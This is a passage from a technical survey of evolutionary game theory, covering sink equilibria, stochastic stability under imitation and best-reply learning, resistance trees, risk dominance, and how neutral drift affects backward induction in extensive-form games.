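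These players, unlike imitators, can keep changing strategy without any experiments. In matching pennies, their choices vary from period to period, while imitators stay at each of the four profiles for a time on the order of 1/μ.

Young's theorem excludes some games in which a strategy is a best reply only to one exact mixture of the opponent's strategies, because a finite sample may never match that mixture. Josephson (2008), in *Stochastic better-reply dynamics in finite games*, avoids this problem with players who accept any strategy that does at least as well against the sampled opponents as the sampled choices in their own role. If a strategy is a better reply to a mixture, it is also a better reply to at least one pure profile in that mixture. Play therefore ends in minimal product sets closed under better replies in all finite games. *Regret Matching with Finite Memory* reaches the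 same kind of set for a rule in which players look back at strategies they regret not having used.

The difference between best and better replies can reverse the outcome, as in a game from Josephson's thesis:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 10 | 10, 1 | 0, 0 |
| B | 10, 1 | 1, 10 | 0, 0 |
| C | 0, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Best repliers spend nearly all their time in the four profiles without C and c, where the two players together earn 11. But at (B, b), player 1 earns only 1 and can get 2 by switching to C. Player 2 then earns nothing and gains by moving to c. At (C, c), they earn 1 each and neither wants to change. (C, c) is the only sink equilibrium, so both better repliers and imitators end up there. Imitators favour high payoffs when they move between sinks, but they still leave a set of high-payoff profiles if better replies lead out of it.

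In Josephson (2009), *Stochastic Adaptation in Finite Games Played by Heterogeneous Populations*, each population contains imitators, best repliers and better repliers. Without experiments, play again ends in a minimal product set closed under better replies, as long as each population has some better repliers, whatever the shares of the three types. Sink equilibria are too small to describe this process, since better repliers in different roles can change strategy at the same time. In Shapley's game, for example, a few better repliers are enough to put the three profiles that both players want to leave back among the long-run outcomes.

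How much information people use can then decide which equilibrium survives. In one of Josephson's examples, both players earn 2 in one equilibrium and 1 in the other. If they fail to coordinate, the player who aimed for the better equilibrium loses 1,000 and the other gets nothing. The results for mixed populations are:

| Sample size | Surviving equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 2 to 501 | The one worth 1 |
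| 502 to 1,003 | Both |
| Above 1,003 | The one worth 2 |

In a small sample, one failure to coordinate is enough to make best repliers abandon the better equilibrium. Populations of only imitators would do somewhat better, keeping both equilibria with samples of up to 502 and only the better one with larger samples. But few people can draw on hundreds of comparable experiences, so the condition that the sample be "sufficiently large" is very hard to meet when failures do this much harm.

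### The cost of selfish behaviour

Computer scientists measure the harm from selfish behaviour by the price of anarchy, which is the social cost of the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest possible social cost. In *The Price of Stochastic Anarchy*, Chung, Ligett and colleagues (2008) replace the worst Nash equilibrium with the worst stochastically stable outcome of imitation. In their variant of the model, players copy the strategy with the highest single payoff in the sample instead of the highest average.

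They apply this to a game in which each person chooses a machine to run a job on. Everyone waits until all the jobs on their machine are finished, and the social cost is the longest wait. Suppose job 1 takes one hour on machine 1 and 100 hours on machine 2, while job 2 takes 100 hours on machine 1 and one hour on machine 2. If both jobs are on their slower machines, both people wait 100 hours. Neither wants to move, because whoever moved would share a machine and wait 101 hours. Replacing 100 with a larger number makes this equilibrium as bad as one likes, so the ordinary price of anarchy has no upper limit.

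Imitators escape if both people switch machines at once. Each then waits one hour and remembers it. Going back is much harder, because a person stays if their sample contains even one success, and it takes at least s experiments to produce a sample without one. For two jobs and two machines, Chung and colleagues prove that the price of stochastic anarchy is 2. If one equilibrium is better for both people, only that one survives, and it is optimal. If each person prefers a different equilibrium, both can survive, but the worse one takes at most twice as long as the optimum to finish both jobs. The ratio can come arbitrarily close to 2. For example, if job 1 takes 1 hour on machine 1 and 0.99 on machine 2, and job 2 takes 1.98 hours on machine 1 and 1 on machine 2, the worse equilibrium takes 1.98 times as long as the optimum.

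With more people and machines, the price still has an upper limit that depends only on their numbers, though the proven limit grows exponentially. In the worst examples Chung and colleagues found, the price is only slightly above the number of machines, and they conjecture that the true price is proportional to that number. Escaping a bad equilibrium may require everyone to make a mistake in the same period, so these results give little indication of how soon it will happen. Chung and colleagues say they use the process to compare the stability of equilibria and do not propose it as a fast way to reach good ones.

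They also connect their work to that of Goemans and colleagues, noting that the stochastically stable outcomes of this process correspond to a subset of the sink equilibria. In the example with 100 hours, both equilibria are sinks, including the one that can be arbitrarily bad. The bound of 2 therefore depends entirely on which sinks are stochastically stable.

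## Which sink equilibrium survives when there are several

When a game has several sink equilibria, play can move from one to another only through changes that lower a player's payoff. As selection becomes stronger, some of these changes become rare much faster than others. The following coordination game shows how this decides which sink survives:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 2 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

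(A, A) and (B, B) are strict equilibria, so each is a sink. Player 1 prefers (A, A) and player 2 prefers (B, B). In the model behind α-Rank, with five members in each population, α = 1 and very rare mutations, the populations spend about 96% of their time at (B, B) and 4% at (A, A). As α grows, the share of time spent at (B, B) approaches 100%.

### The resistance of a losing step

If a mutant earns Δ less than the incumbents, its fixation probability is approximately e^(−(m−1)αΔ) for large α. The resistance of a step is the exponential rate at which its probability vanishes, which Newton calls the step's cost in *Building Stable Conventions* (2018). If noise is measured by e^(−α), a losing step has resistance (m − 1)Δ. Steps in which the mutant earns at least as much as the incumbents have resistance zero, because their fixation probabilities do not vanish.

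At (A, A), a mutant in player 1's population loses 5 and a mutant in player 2's population loses 2. At (B, B), a mutant in either population loses 3. With m = 5, the easiest exit therefore has resistance 8 from (A, A) and 12 from (B, B). After an exit, the players are miscoordinated and either can gain by matching the other, so play moves to the other equilibrium about half the time.

For large α, the weight of (B, B) is about ½e^((m−1)α) times that of (A, A). The ½ appears because (B, B) has two equally easy exits and (A, A) has only one. For α = 1 the formula gives about 27, close to the exact ratio of 26, and for α = 2 it gives about 1,490.

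In any 2×2 game with two strict equilibria, imitation selects the equilibrium where the smallest loss from a deviation is larger. Which sink survives therefore depends on the sizes of the payoffs, although the set of sinks depends only on the order of each player's payoffs.

Play leaves a sink with several profiles from the profile where the deviating player gives up the least. Basu and Weibull's game adds a third strategy to matching pennies, in which the winner gets 3 and the loser 2. A losing player who switches to the third strategy gives up 2, while a player who leaves the strict equilibrium, where both use the third strategy, gives up 1, so the four matching-pennies profiles survive. If the loser got 0.5 instead of 2, the strict equilibrium would survive, even though it gives each player 1 and the cycle would give each an average of 1.75.

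### Resistance trees

With two sinks, we only need to compare the easiest path from each to the other. For more than two, economists use Freidlin and Wentzell's method, which Young adapted to finite Markov chains. The method starts from an exact formula for the stationary distribution. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) also uses this formula in its proofs.

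A tree rooted at state x consists of one outgoing move from every other state, chosen so that following the moves leads to x from everywhere. Each tree has a product, obtained by multiplying the probabilities of its moves, and the stationary weight of x is proportional to the sum of these products over all trees rooted at x. For example, in the three-state chain where leaving A takes one mistake and leaving C takes two, each state has a single tree. The products are 0.3ε² for A, ε³ for B and 0.2ε for C, which are the proportions found earlier.

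If each move has a probability of about e^(−αr), where r is its resistance, the product for a tree is about e^(−α × total resistance). As α grows, the tree with the smallest total dominates the sum. In the example game the four profiles form a square, and each is the root of four trees:

| Root | Smallest total resistance | Number of trees with this total |
|---|---|---|
| (A, A) | 3(m − 1) | 4 |
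| (B, B) | 2(m − 1) | 2 |
| (A, B) | 5(m − 1) | 3 |
| (B, A) | 5(m − 1) | 1 |

(B, B) has the smallest total, and the numbers of trees give the factor 2/4 in the ratio of the weights.

Listing all trees quickly becomes impractical, but Young showed that one can work with the recurrent classes of the noise-free process, which here are the sinks:

1. For every ordered pair of sinks, find the path from one to the other with the least total resistance. Gains and ties along the way cost nothing.
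2. For each sink, find the tree on the sinks, rooted there, with the smallest total. This total is the sink's stochastic potential.
3. The sinks with the smallest stochastic potential keep positive weight, and all others lose theirs.

It is tempting to skip the trees and choose the sink that is hardest to leave, but this can give the wrong answer. Suppose both players always receive the same payoff:

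| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 6 |

In units of m − 1, the minimum resistance to leaving is 2 for (A, A), 1 for (B, B) and 6 for (C, C). The lowest-resistance transitions from (A, A) and (B, B) lead only to each other. Reaching (C, C) has a resistance of 10 from (A, A) and 9 from (B, B). The minimum total resistance is 7 for a tree rooted at (A, A), 8 for one rooted at (B, B) and 11 for one rooted at (C, C), so (A, A) survives.

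The shortcut of picking the sink that is hardest to leave works if the resistance of a path between two sinks depends only on the sink it leaves. Every tree rooted at a given sink then has the same total resistance, the sum of the exit resistances of all the other sinks. This total is smallest for the sink with the highest exit resistance. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) proves that path resistances in its learning model depend only on the sink being left.

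In coordination games where disagreement pays nothing, imitation selects the equilibrium whose worse-off player earns most. This is because a mutant who switches to any other convention loses the whole payoff, and the other role then gains by following. In Young's marriage game, the exit cost is 1 for each kind of sole ownership and 3 for joint ownership, so joint ownership survives. It also survives when players best reply with occasional errors.

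### Risk dominance and the units of payoff

Best repliers and imitators do not always end up at the same equilibrium. Under Harsanyi and Selten's criterion of risk dominance, the equilibrium selected in a 2×2 game is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating. In the example game the product is 5 × 2 = 10 at (A, A) and 3 × 3 = 9 at (B, B), so (A, A) is risk-dominant. Young found that the stochastically stable equilibria of his model are essentially the risk-dominant ones in 2×2 games, but this does not hold for larger games.

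In Young's model, play leaves an equilibrium when players in one role make enough errors to change the other role's best reply. At (A, A), player 2 switches to B once at least 2/5 of player 1's sampled choices are B. At (B, B), player 1 switches to A once at least 3/8 of player 2's sampled choices are A. In a sample of 40, leaving (A, A) takes 16 errors and leaving (B, B) takes 15, so (A, A) survives.

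Doubling player 2's payoffs, to 4 at (A, A) and 6 at (B, B), changes the products to 20 and 18 but leaves the fractions at 2/5 and 3/8, so (A, A) is still risk-dominant. But for imitators, the smallest loss is now 4 at (A, A) and 3 at (B, B), so they switch to (A, A), which has about 98% of the weight when m = 5 and α = 1.

Payoffs in the imitation model represent behaviour as well as preferences. As in standard utility theory, multiplying player 2's payoffs by a positive number leaves that player's preferences unchanged, but doubling them makes members of player 2's population respond twice as sharply to payoff differences. A larger population has a similar effect. If player 1's population keeps its five members and the original payoffs apply, (A, A) survives under strong selection once player 2's population has at least eight members. An observer who knows only people's preferences therefore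 cannot tell which equilibrium imitation will select.

The two criteria agree in symmetric 2×2 games if the populations are equally large and respond equally sharply. Both players then lose the same amount by leaving a given equilibrium, so the equilibrium with the larger loss also has the larger product of losses.

### When every losing step is equally likely

The infinite-α version of α-Rank, which Rowland and colleagues also describe, needs a small perturbation to connect the sinks. If this perturbation gives every losing step the same probability ε, the ranking can differ completely from the one for a large finite α.

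With a uniform ε, a step that loses 2 is as likely as a step that loses 5, and the resistance of a path is the number of losing steps in it. In the example game, one such step is enough to leave either equilibrium. Each equilibrium has two exits, and each exit leads to the other equilibrium half the time, so both equilibria have a weight of one half.

| Process | Original game | Player 2's payoffs doubled |
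|---|---|---|
| Pairwise imitation, rare mutation, then strong selection | (B, B) | (A, A) |
| Best replies with uniform errors, large samples | (A, A) | (A, A) |
| Better replies, every losing step has probability ε | Half each | Half each |

The uniform ε and a large finite α both give the two equilibria of the battle of the sexes equal weight, but they differ in Young's marriage game. There, the uniform ε gives each of the three conventions a third of the weight, while a large α puts nearly all of it on joint ownership. The uniform version has the advantage that it depends only on the preference graph, so it doesn't require comparing the players' payoff units. But the populations in the original model do not make all losing changes at the same rate.

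### Games with an exact potential

For games with an exact potential, a formula gives the weights at every selection strength, not just in the limit. An exact potential is a function Φ on the pure profiles that, whenever one player changes strategy, changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. An ordinal potential only has to change in the same direction as the payoff.

Let a change from profile s to profile t raise the player's payoff by Δ = Φ(t) − Φ(s). Dividing the fixation probability of this change by that of its reverse gives

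ρ(Δ) / ρ(−Δ) = e^((m−1)αΔ).

In α-Rank, mutants try both changes equally often. The chain therefore moves equally often in both directions between s and t if λ(t)/λ(s) = e^((m−1)αΔ), and the weights

λ(s) ∝ e^((m−1)αΦ(s))

satisfy this for every pair of neighbouring profiles at once. As with the battle of the sexes, such weights are stationary. When α grows, all the weight goes to the profiles where Φ is largest.

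If all players always receive the same payoff as each other, that payoff is a potential, so imitators end up at the best outcome for everyone. This explains the result in the 3×3 game above. In other games, the potential can be largest at a worse outcome. In the stag hunt between the spotter and the archer, one potential is 2 when both hunt hare, 1 when both hunt stag and 0 otherwise, so pairwise imitators end up hunting hare.

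The original 2×2 example has no exact potential. On a trip around the square from (A, A) through (A, B), (B, B) and (B, A) back to (A, A), the moving players' payoffs change by −2, 3, −3 and 5. An exact potential would require these changes to sum to zero, but they sum to 3. Multiplying player 2's payoffs by 1.6 makes the sum zero and gives a potential of 3.2 at (A, A) and 3 at (B, B). Imitation then selects the risk-dominant equilibrium, as it does in every 2×2 coordination game with an exact potential, because an exact potential requires the players' payoff units to match.

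Potential maximisers also survive under binary log-linear learning, as *Binary Log-Linear Learning with Stochastic Communication Links* (2014) explains. Under this rule, one player at a time compares the current action with one alternative and usually takes the better of the two. For m = 2, the fixation probability under imitation reduces to the log-linear switching probability, 1/(1 + e^(−αΔ)), so a population of two imitators behaves like a single log-linear learner. In a game with an exact potential, a larger population has the same long-run distribution as a log-linear learner with less noise.

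### Can error rates select any outcome?

All these selection results depend on how likely different errors are. Bergin and Lipman proved that freely varying mutation rates can select anything that is stationary without mutation. Their theorem requires only that transition probabilities vary continuously with the mutation rates, that mutations connect all the states, and that the mutation rate in a state affect just the moves out of it.

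Bergin and Lipman's proof uses a fixed-point theorem instead of trees. They fix a small total for the mutation rates and divide it between the absorbing states. Each division produces a long-run distribution. If a state's share of the total is zero, play never leaves that state once it arrives, so any state with a positive share has no weight in that distribution. Given this behaviour at the extremes, the theorem implies that the intermediate divisions must produce every possible distribution.

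Letting mutation rates differ between profiles allows even more long-run outcomes for imitators than for best repliers, because imitators stay at every pure profile until someone mutates. In the example game with m = 5 and α = 1, imitators normally spend about nine millionths of their time at the miscoordinated profile (A, B). If they mutated a million times less often there than elsewhere, they would spend about 90% of their time there.

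People who earn nothing have no obvious reason to be so reluctant to experiment. A fixed ratio between the mutation rates also stops mattering as selection becomes stronger, because the sinks' advantage eventually outweighs any constant factor. (A, B) survives in the long run only if its mutation rate vanishes faster than the others as mutations become rare.

Selection strength is different because it appears in the exponent. Suppose people at (A, A) respond to payoff differences 1.6 times as sharply as people at (B, B). The resistance of the easiest exit from (A, A) then rises from 2(m − 1) to 3.2(m − 1), and (A, A) survives instead of (B, B). This difference is modest, and Bergin and Lipman suggest that something like it might occur because better replies may be more obvious or more rewarding in some states than in others. For pairwise imitation, their objection is therefore strongest against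 the choice between sinks.

### Explaining the errors

Bergin and Lipman concluded that economists need a model of why mutations occur. One reply comes from van Damme and Weibull (2000), in *Evolution and refinement with endogenous mistake probabilities*, who assume that people can make fewer mistakes if they take more care, but that care is costly. A player who keeps the mistake probability at ε pays δ · v(ε), where v describes the effort and δ its importance relative to the game. If a mistake loses l, the best choice of ε satisfies

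−v′(ε) = l/δ.

In one of van Damme and Weibull's examples, v(ε) = ε − ln ε, and the probability of a mistake that loses l is ε = δ/(δ + l). Larger losses make mistakes less likely, but as δ goes to zero, the probabilities of mistakes that lose 2 and 3 approach a ratio of 3 to 2. A constant ratio like this does not affect which states survive. Under certain regularity conditions, van Damme and Weibull show this for general games and recover Young's results, including the selection of the risk-dominant equilibrium in 2×2 games.

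Their result does not hold for imitators, for whom the corresponding ratio is about e^((m−1)α) and grows without limit. It depends on the assumption that avoiding mistakes completely is infinitely costly. If we instead take v(ε) = ε ln ε − ε + 2, which stays finite as ε goes to zero, the condition gives ε = e^(−l/δ). Mistakes with different losses then vanish at different speeds, as they do under imitation.

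Van Damme and Weibull also note that risk dominance is so robust in symmetric 2×2 games because leaving the risk-dominant equilibrium takes more errors and each error there loses the player more payoff. They warn that this reasoning does not apply to asymmetric games. The example game shows how it can fail, because best repliers need more errors to leave (A, A), but player 2 loses only 2 by making one.

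*Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005) argues that van Damme and Weibull's result comes from players considering payoff losses, not from the cost of control. For example, Bergin and Lipman's coordination game has equilibria that pay 8 and 6. A player who leaves the better one still gets 4, while a player who leaves the worse one gets nothing, so the losses are 4 and 6. Errors are rarer in the equilibrium that pays 6 if players are more careful when they have more to lose, but rarer in the one that pays 8 if players experiment less when they are already doing well, as Bergin and Lipman suggest. Pairwise imitators compare strategies by their payoff differences, so their errors depend on the losses.

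Newton looks for conditions under which the exact error model does not matter. For games with two strategies, he builds on a theorem by Peski about an asymmetry in favour of A. Roughly, the asymmetry holds if, for any two situations where everyone who plays B in the first plays A in the second, a switch to B in the first is never more likely than a switch to A in the second. The state where everyone plays A is then stochastically stable. Newton proves that if each person's choice rule has this asymmetry, the whole process has it too, even when some people imitate and others choose best replies, so stochastic stability can be shown without using trees.

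The condition fails in the example game because player 1 loses 5 by leaving (A, A) and 3 by leaving (B, B), while player 2 loses 2 and 3, respectively. Doubling player 2's payoffs still leaves player 2 with more to lose at (B, B). In a 2×2 game, the units of payoff cannot change which equilibrium survives when every role has more to lose at the same one, but they matter when the roles differ.

### Recent selection results

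Several papers from 2025 and 2026 use resistance trees to study how people's attitudes or learning rules affect which equilibrium survives. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* considers a single population whose members are uncertain which action their opponent will take. The equilibrium with the higher payoff survives if their liking for risk is above a threshold, and the safer one survives if it is below.

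In *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games*, Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang (2026) allow attitudes to risk to differ within the population. In their example, two people who both choose A get 4 each, and two who both choose B get 2 each. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gets nothing and the one who chose B gets 3. Thirty percent of the population like risk and the rest dislike it. The risk-seekers prefer A once about 2% of the population choose it, while the others prefer A only once about 88% do. The population can therefore settle on A, on B, or in a polarised state where the risk-seekers choose A and the others choose B.

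In a population of 100, the numbers of mistakes needed to move between these states are:

| From | To | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at B | Polarised | 3 |
| Everyone at A | Polarised | 13 |
| Polarised | Everyone at B | 28 |
| Polarised | Everyone at A | 58 |

The smallest tree for the polarised state totals 3 + 13 = 16, compared with 13 + 28 = 41 for everyone at B and 3 + 58 = 61 for everyone at A. The population therefore spends nearly all its time polarised when mistakes are rare. The average payoff is then 1.97, compared with 2 if everyone chose B and 4 if everyone chose A. Mohammadi and colleagues show that a planner can move the population to A by making enough people sufficiently fond of risk. Changing a few people greatly or nearly everyone slightly is not enough.

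Other work concerns rules that engineers could give to artificial agents. *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (2025) uses trees to find which equilibria such a rule selects in general games. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (2025) obtains a minimum-resistance result for agents who observe their payoffs with small errors. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (2026) examines how a stubborn player who deviates from the learning rule affects the selection of efficient outcomes. That player's moves add no resistance, so a path that would otherwise require several unlikely events may need fewer.

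### Starting points instead of selection

The long run can take far too long to reach for any of these results to apply. In the example game with populations of five and α = 1, it takes about 13,000 mutations on average to move play from (A, A) to (B, B). With populations of 50, it takes about 10⁴³. At that size, (B, B) has almost all the weight in the stationary distribution, but populations that start at (A, A) will in practice never leave it.

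Hakim and colleagues propose keeping all the sinks and calculating how likely play is to reach each from a given start. They treat a game as a map from a probability distribution over starting points to one over sinks. Play follows a noisy version of the replicator dynamic, and near a pure profile the probability of each improving move is proportional to its gain. From (A, B), player 1 can gain 3 by moving to B and player 2 can gain 2 by moving to A, so play reaches (B, B) with probability 3/5 and (A, A) with probability 2/5. From (B, A), it reaches (A, A) with probability 5/8.

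For longer paths, let h(s) be the probability of ending in a particular sink from profile s. It is 1 inside that sink, 0 inside every other sink, and elsewhere

h(s) = Σₜ p(s, t) · h(t),

where p(s, t) is the probability of moving from s to t. This is a system of linear equations, but ties complicate it, because Hakim and colleagues give them a probability that goes to zero. Play can then spend a very long time in a set of profiles that it can leave only through a tie, which they call a pseudosink. The Nash equilibrium (M, R) in Basu and Weibull's 3×2 game is one with a single profile.

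Play in a pseudosink settles into a stable pattern before it leaves, so the probability of reaching each sink is the same from all its profiles. The algorithm merges these profiles into one and weights each exit by how much time play spends next to it. Merging can create new pseudosinks, so the algorithm repeats this step until none are left, then deletes the remaining ties and solves the equations. Its running time grows at most as the 4/3 power of the number of arrows. The algorithm works when play starts at pure profiles. For mixed starting points, Hakim and colleagues estimate the probabilities by simulation, which their experiments suggest is accurate even for fairly large games.

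The probabilities are slightly different for imitators under strong selection, because all strict improvements are equally likely. From either miscoordinated profile, they reach each equilibrium half the time.

This approach requires someone to supply a distribution over starting points, but it can be much less sensitive to payoff units than long-run selection is. If all four profiles of the example game are equally likely starting points, the model of Hakim and colleagues gives (A, A) a probability of 50.6%, and doubling player 2's payoffs changes this by less than 0.1 percentage points. The same doubling raises the long-run share of (A, A) among imitators from 4% to 98%.

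## Ties, signalling games and backward induction

In the battle of the sexes, both players choose once, at the same time, and any player who changes strategy alone gets a different payoff. But ties are typical in games with several stages. A strategy in such a game specifies a choice at every decision the player might face, including decisions that play never reaches. Two strategies that differ only at an unreached decision lead to the same outcome, so they earn the same payoff. Veller and Hayward point out that multi-stage games therefore typically have no strict equilibria.

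Suppose the man chooses first and the woman sees his choice before making hers. She must decide how to respond to each of his options, ballet or rugby, so she has four strategies. Whatever he does, one of her two planned responses goes unused, and she can change it without affecting her payoff, so no profile of this game is a strict equilibrium.

Selection has no effect on the unused parts of a plan, so they change only by chance, which biologists call neutral drift. A mutant who ties with the incumbents still takes over with probability 1/m. The takeover does not harm the mutant's own population, but it can change what is best for the other populations.

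### The entry game

A firm can enter a market or stay out. If it enters, the incumbent firm can accommodate it or fight a price war. The entrant's payoff comes first:

| | Accommodate | Fight |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| Enter | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has two pure Nash equilibria. In the first, the entrant enters and the incumbent accommodates. In the second, the entrant stays out because the incumbent would fight. Many economists reject the second because the threat isn't credible. Once the entrant is in the market, fighting would cost the incumbent 2.

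Backward induction makes this objection precise. It starts with the last decisions and works back to the first, choosing the best action at each given the later choices. The result is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which every planned action is a best reply from that point on, even at decisions that play never reaches. Here the incumbent would accommodate entry, so the entrant enters.

Imitators reach the same outcome without such reasoning. While all entrants stay out, incumbents earn 3 whether they would fight or accommodate, so their population can drift to accommodation and eventually does. An entrant who then enters earns 2 instead of 1, and the others copy it. The populations do not return to the earlier state, because at (Enter, Accommodate) either player would lose by changing strategy.

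The preference graph represents the drift as a tie arrow from (Stay out, Fight) to (Stay out, Accommodate). With this arrow included, (Enter, Accommodate) is the only sink equilibrium. If only strict improvements counted as arrows, no arrow would leave (Stay out, Fight), and this threat-based equilibrium would look as permanent as (Enter, Accommodate). It is what Hakim and colleagues call a pseudosink.

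The threat doesn't last long either. Under strong selection, moving from (Stay out, Fight) to (Enter, Accommodate) takes 2(m + 2) mutations on average. If each population has 50 members, that is 104 mutations, compared with about 10⁴³ between the strict equilibria of the earlier coordination game.

The results are similar under weaker selection. The entry game has an exact potential of 1 at (Enter, Accommodate), 0 at both profiles where the entrant stays out, and −1 at (Enter, Fight). With α = 0.1 and 50 members in each population, the formula for such games implies that the populations spend 98.5% of the time at (Enter, Accommodate) and 0.7% at each of the two profiles without entry. When entrants stay out, incumbents are therefore equally likely to be playing Accommodate or Fight.

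### Why the backward-induction profile is always in the sink

The argument extends to every finite game of perfect information, where players move one at a time and see all earlier moves. In these games, the preference graph has a path of arrows from any profile to the backward-induction profile. The path starts with the last decisions in the game. If a player's planned action there is not the best one, the player switches to the best one. The switch raises the player's payoff if play reaches that decision and leaves it unchanged (a tie) otherwise, so the graph has an arrow for it in both cases. Players then revise the decisions just before these in the same way, and so on back to the start of the game.

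Every sink equilibrium must therefore contain that profile. If backward induction gives a unique profile, the game has exactly one sink, since two different sinks cannot overlap. The argument fails without tie arrows, because many of the corrections happen at decisions that play does not reach.

Matros proves a similar result for imitators who sample past play. They see what happened in earlier rounds, but not what players would have done at decisions that were not reached. At a decision that appears in their sample, they copy the action that earned the most. At any other decision they pick an action at random, so drift in this model needs no mutations. If no player moves more than once along any path through the game, each of the smallest sets of outcomes in which play can settle contains a backward-induction outcome.

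But the sink may also contain other outcomes. Matros rules them out for people who choose best replies, provided that no player can leave the backward-induction path and enter a part of the game that contains a higher payoff for that player. The same condition rules them out in the preference graph. A player who leaves the path gets a lower payoff no matter what the others plan to do off the path, so drift in those plans never makes leaving worthwhile. The sink then consists of all the profiles that produce the backward-induction outcome.

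The entry game meets this condition, and so does the battle of the sexes when the man moves first. He goes to the rugby and the woman follows, which gives him a payoff of 2, while the ballet could give him at most 1. The sink has two profiles. In one, the women would follow the men anywhere, as backward induction prescribes. In the other, they would go to the rugby even if the men went to the ballet. Under strong selection the populations spend half their time at each profile. Imitation therefore selects the backward induction outcome here, but the populations play the backward induction profile only half the time.

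### How drift can undermine backward induction

Nöldeke and Samuelson (1993), in *An evolutionary analysis of backward and forward induction*, showed that in longer games drift can also lead away from the backward-induction outcome. Their best-known example has three players, each of whom moves at most once:

| Course of play | Payoffs to players 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|
| Player 1 stops | 0, 0, 0 |
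| Player 1 continues, player 2 stops | 1, 1, 1 |
| Both continue, player 3 goes left | −1, 5, −1 |
| Both continue, player 3 goes right | −1, −1, 5 |

Player 3 would go right, so player 2 should stop, and player 1 should continue. Everyone then earns 1. Imitators can leave this outcome as follows:

1. Player 2 stops, so play never reaches player 3, whose population drifts from right to left.
2. Player 2 can now earn 5 by continuing, and that population switches.
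3. Player 1 now earns −1 and switches to stopping, which pays 0.

After the third step, neither later decision matters. Player 1 keeps stopping until player 2's population drifts back to stopping, and then gains by continuing again. The only sink equilibrium contains all eight profiles.

With 50 members in each population and strong selection, the imitation process behind α-Rank spends 44% of its time at the outcome where everyone earns 1. For 55% of the time, player 1 stops at once and everyone earns nothing. Larger populations don't make the first outcome more common, and the two shares approach 7/16 and 9/16. This is because the process can leave the backward-induction profile only through ties, as is also true of the profiles in which player 1 stops and player 2 would continue. All these exits become rarer at the same rate as the populations grow.

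Nöldeke and Samuelson use a different process, described in Kuzmics (2004), *Stochastic evolutionary stability in extensive form games of perfect information*. Each person has an action and a conjecture about what everyone else does. In each period, each person learns with probability σ. A person who learns corrects the conjecture wherever play reveals what others do, then chooses a best reply to it. Suppose player 3's population has drifted to the left while the others still expect it to go right. One mutant in player 2's population continues, which reveals that player 3's population goes left. If all of player 2's population learns before anyone in player 3's does, it switches to continuing, and if player 1's population learns next, it stops.

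A single mutation is enough to start this, so the outcome with payoffs of zero keeps positive weight as μ goes to zero. But learning in exactly this order has probability σ^m · (1 − σ)^m · σ^m, which is about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁶ with σ = 1/2 and 50 members in each population. Kuzmics notes that the probability of less demanding routes also vanishes as the populations grow. When mutation is the only noise that goes to zero, any event that needs no mutation counts as easy, however improbable it is.

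Players sometimes do better when play leaves the backward-induction outcome. In one of Matros's examples, that outcome gives the three players payoffs of 2, 1 and 2. If player 2's choice drifts at a decision that play does not reach, player 1 can switch to an outcome with payoffs of 10, 2 and 3. But player 2 can then move play to a third outcome, with payoffs of 1, 10 and 15, after which player 1 prefers to return to the original path. All three outcomes persist in the long run.

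### Large populations and Hart's theorem

In *Evolutionary Dynamics and Backward Induction*, Hart (2002) proved that backward induction can prevail if populations grow as mutations become rare. The model has one population for each decision in the game. In each period, one randomly drawn member of each population may change its action. It switches with probability σ to an action that earns strictly more against the current populations, if there is one, and mutates with probability μ.

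The theorem covers games of perfect information with a unique backward-induction profile. Let m be the size of the smallest population. If

μ → 0 and m → ∞, with μm ≥ δ for some fixed δ > 0,

then for every ε > 0, the long-run probability that at least a share 1 − ε of every population plays its backward-induction action goes to one. This includes populations whose decisions play hardly ever reaches. Since one member per population is drawn each period, μm is the expected number of mutations in m periods, which one can think of as a generation. This number may be small, but it must not shrink to zero.

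Large populations matter because a rare mutant survives in them for a long time. In the three-player game with m = 1,000, μ = 0.0001 and σ = 1/2, a mutant who continues appears in player 2's population about once every 20,000 periods. It can switch back only when it is drawn, which happens about once every 1,000 periods, and it then switches half the time, so it lasts about 2,000 periods. Play therefore reaches player 3 about 10% of the time. On average, a drawn member of player 3's population who plans to go left switches to the right with a probability of about 5%, while mutation turns a drawn member the other way with a probability of only 0.005%.

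Hart shows that the several mutations needed for selection to act at a decision further from the usual path can happen one after another. If they had to happen at once, selection there would be extremely weak. A mutant at an unreached decision earns the same as everyone else, so selection does not remove it, and in a large population it will probably still be there when a mutant at an earlier decision makes play reach the later one. The waiting time is then of order 1/μ instead of 1/μ².

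Hart extends the theorem to imitation in which the chance of adopting a better action is proportional to the share of the population already using it. These imitators adopt an equally good action only by mutation. Mutation therefore pushes an idle population towards an even mix of actions, so when play reaches that population, some members are likely to have the action that is best. The imitators in the earlier calculation also copy actions that tie. With rare mutations, their whole population can end up going left, with no one to copy when going right becomes profitable. That calculation also fixes m as μ goes to zero, so μm goes to zero and Hart's condition fails.

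The condition on μm may be too strong for some processes and too weak for others. Gorodeisky (2003), in *Evolutionary Stability for Large Populations*, shows that Hart's result holds without it. For Nöldeke and Samuelson's process, Kuzmics proves the corresponding result under the stronger condition that μm goes to infinity. Each action then almost always has at least one player using it, so play reaches every decision and false conjectures soon disappear.

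Large populations do not guarantee the backward-induction outcome under every process. Xu (2013), in *The Instability of Backward Induction in Evolutionary Dynamics*, finds games where another equilibrium outcome can survive at any population size, and where the backward-induction outcome may not be stable in large populations. In another paper, Xu studies people who switch to best replies in a "centipede-trust game". The backward-induction outcome and one that is better for everyone both remain stochastically stable as the populations grow to infinity.

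### Learning to signal

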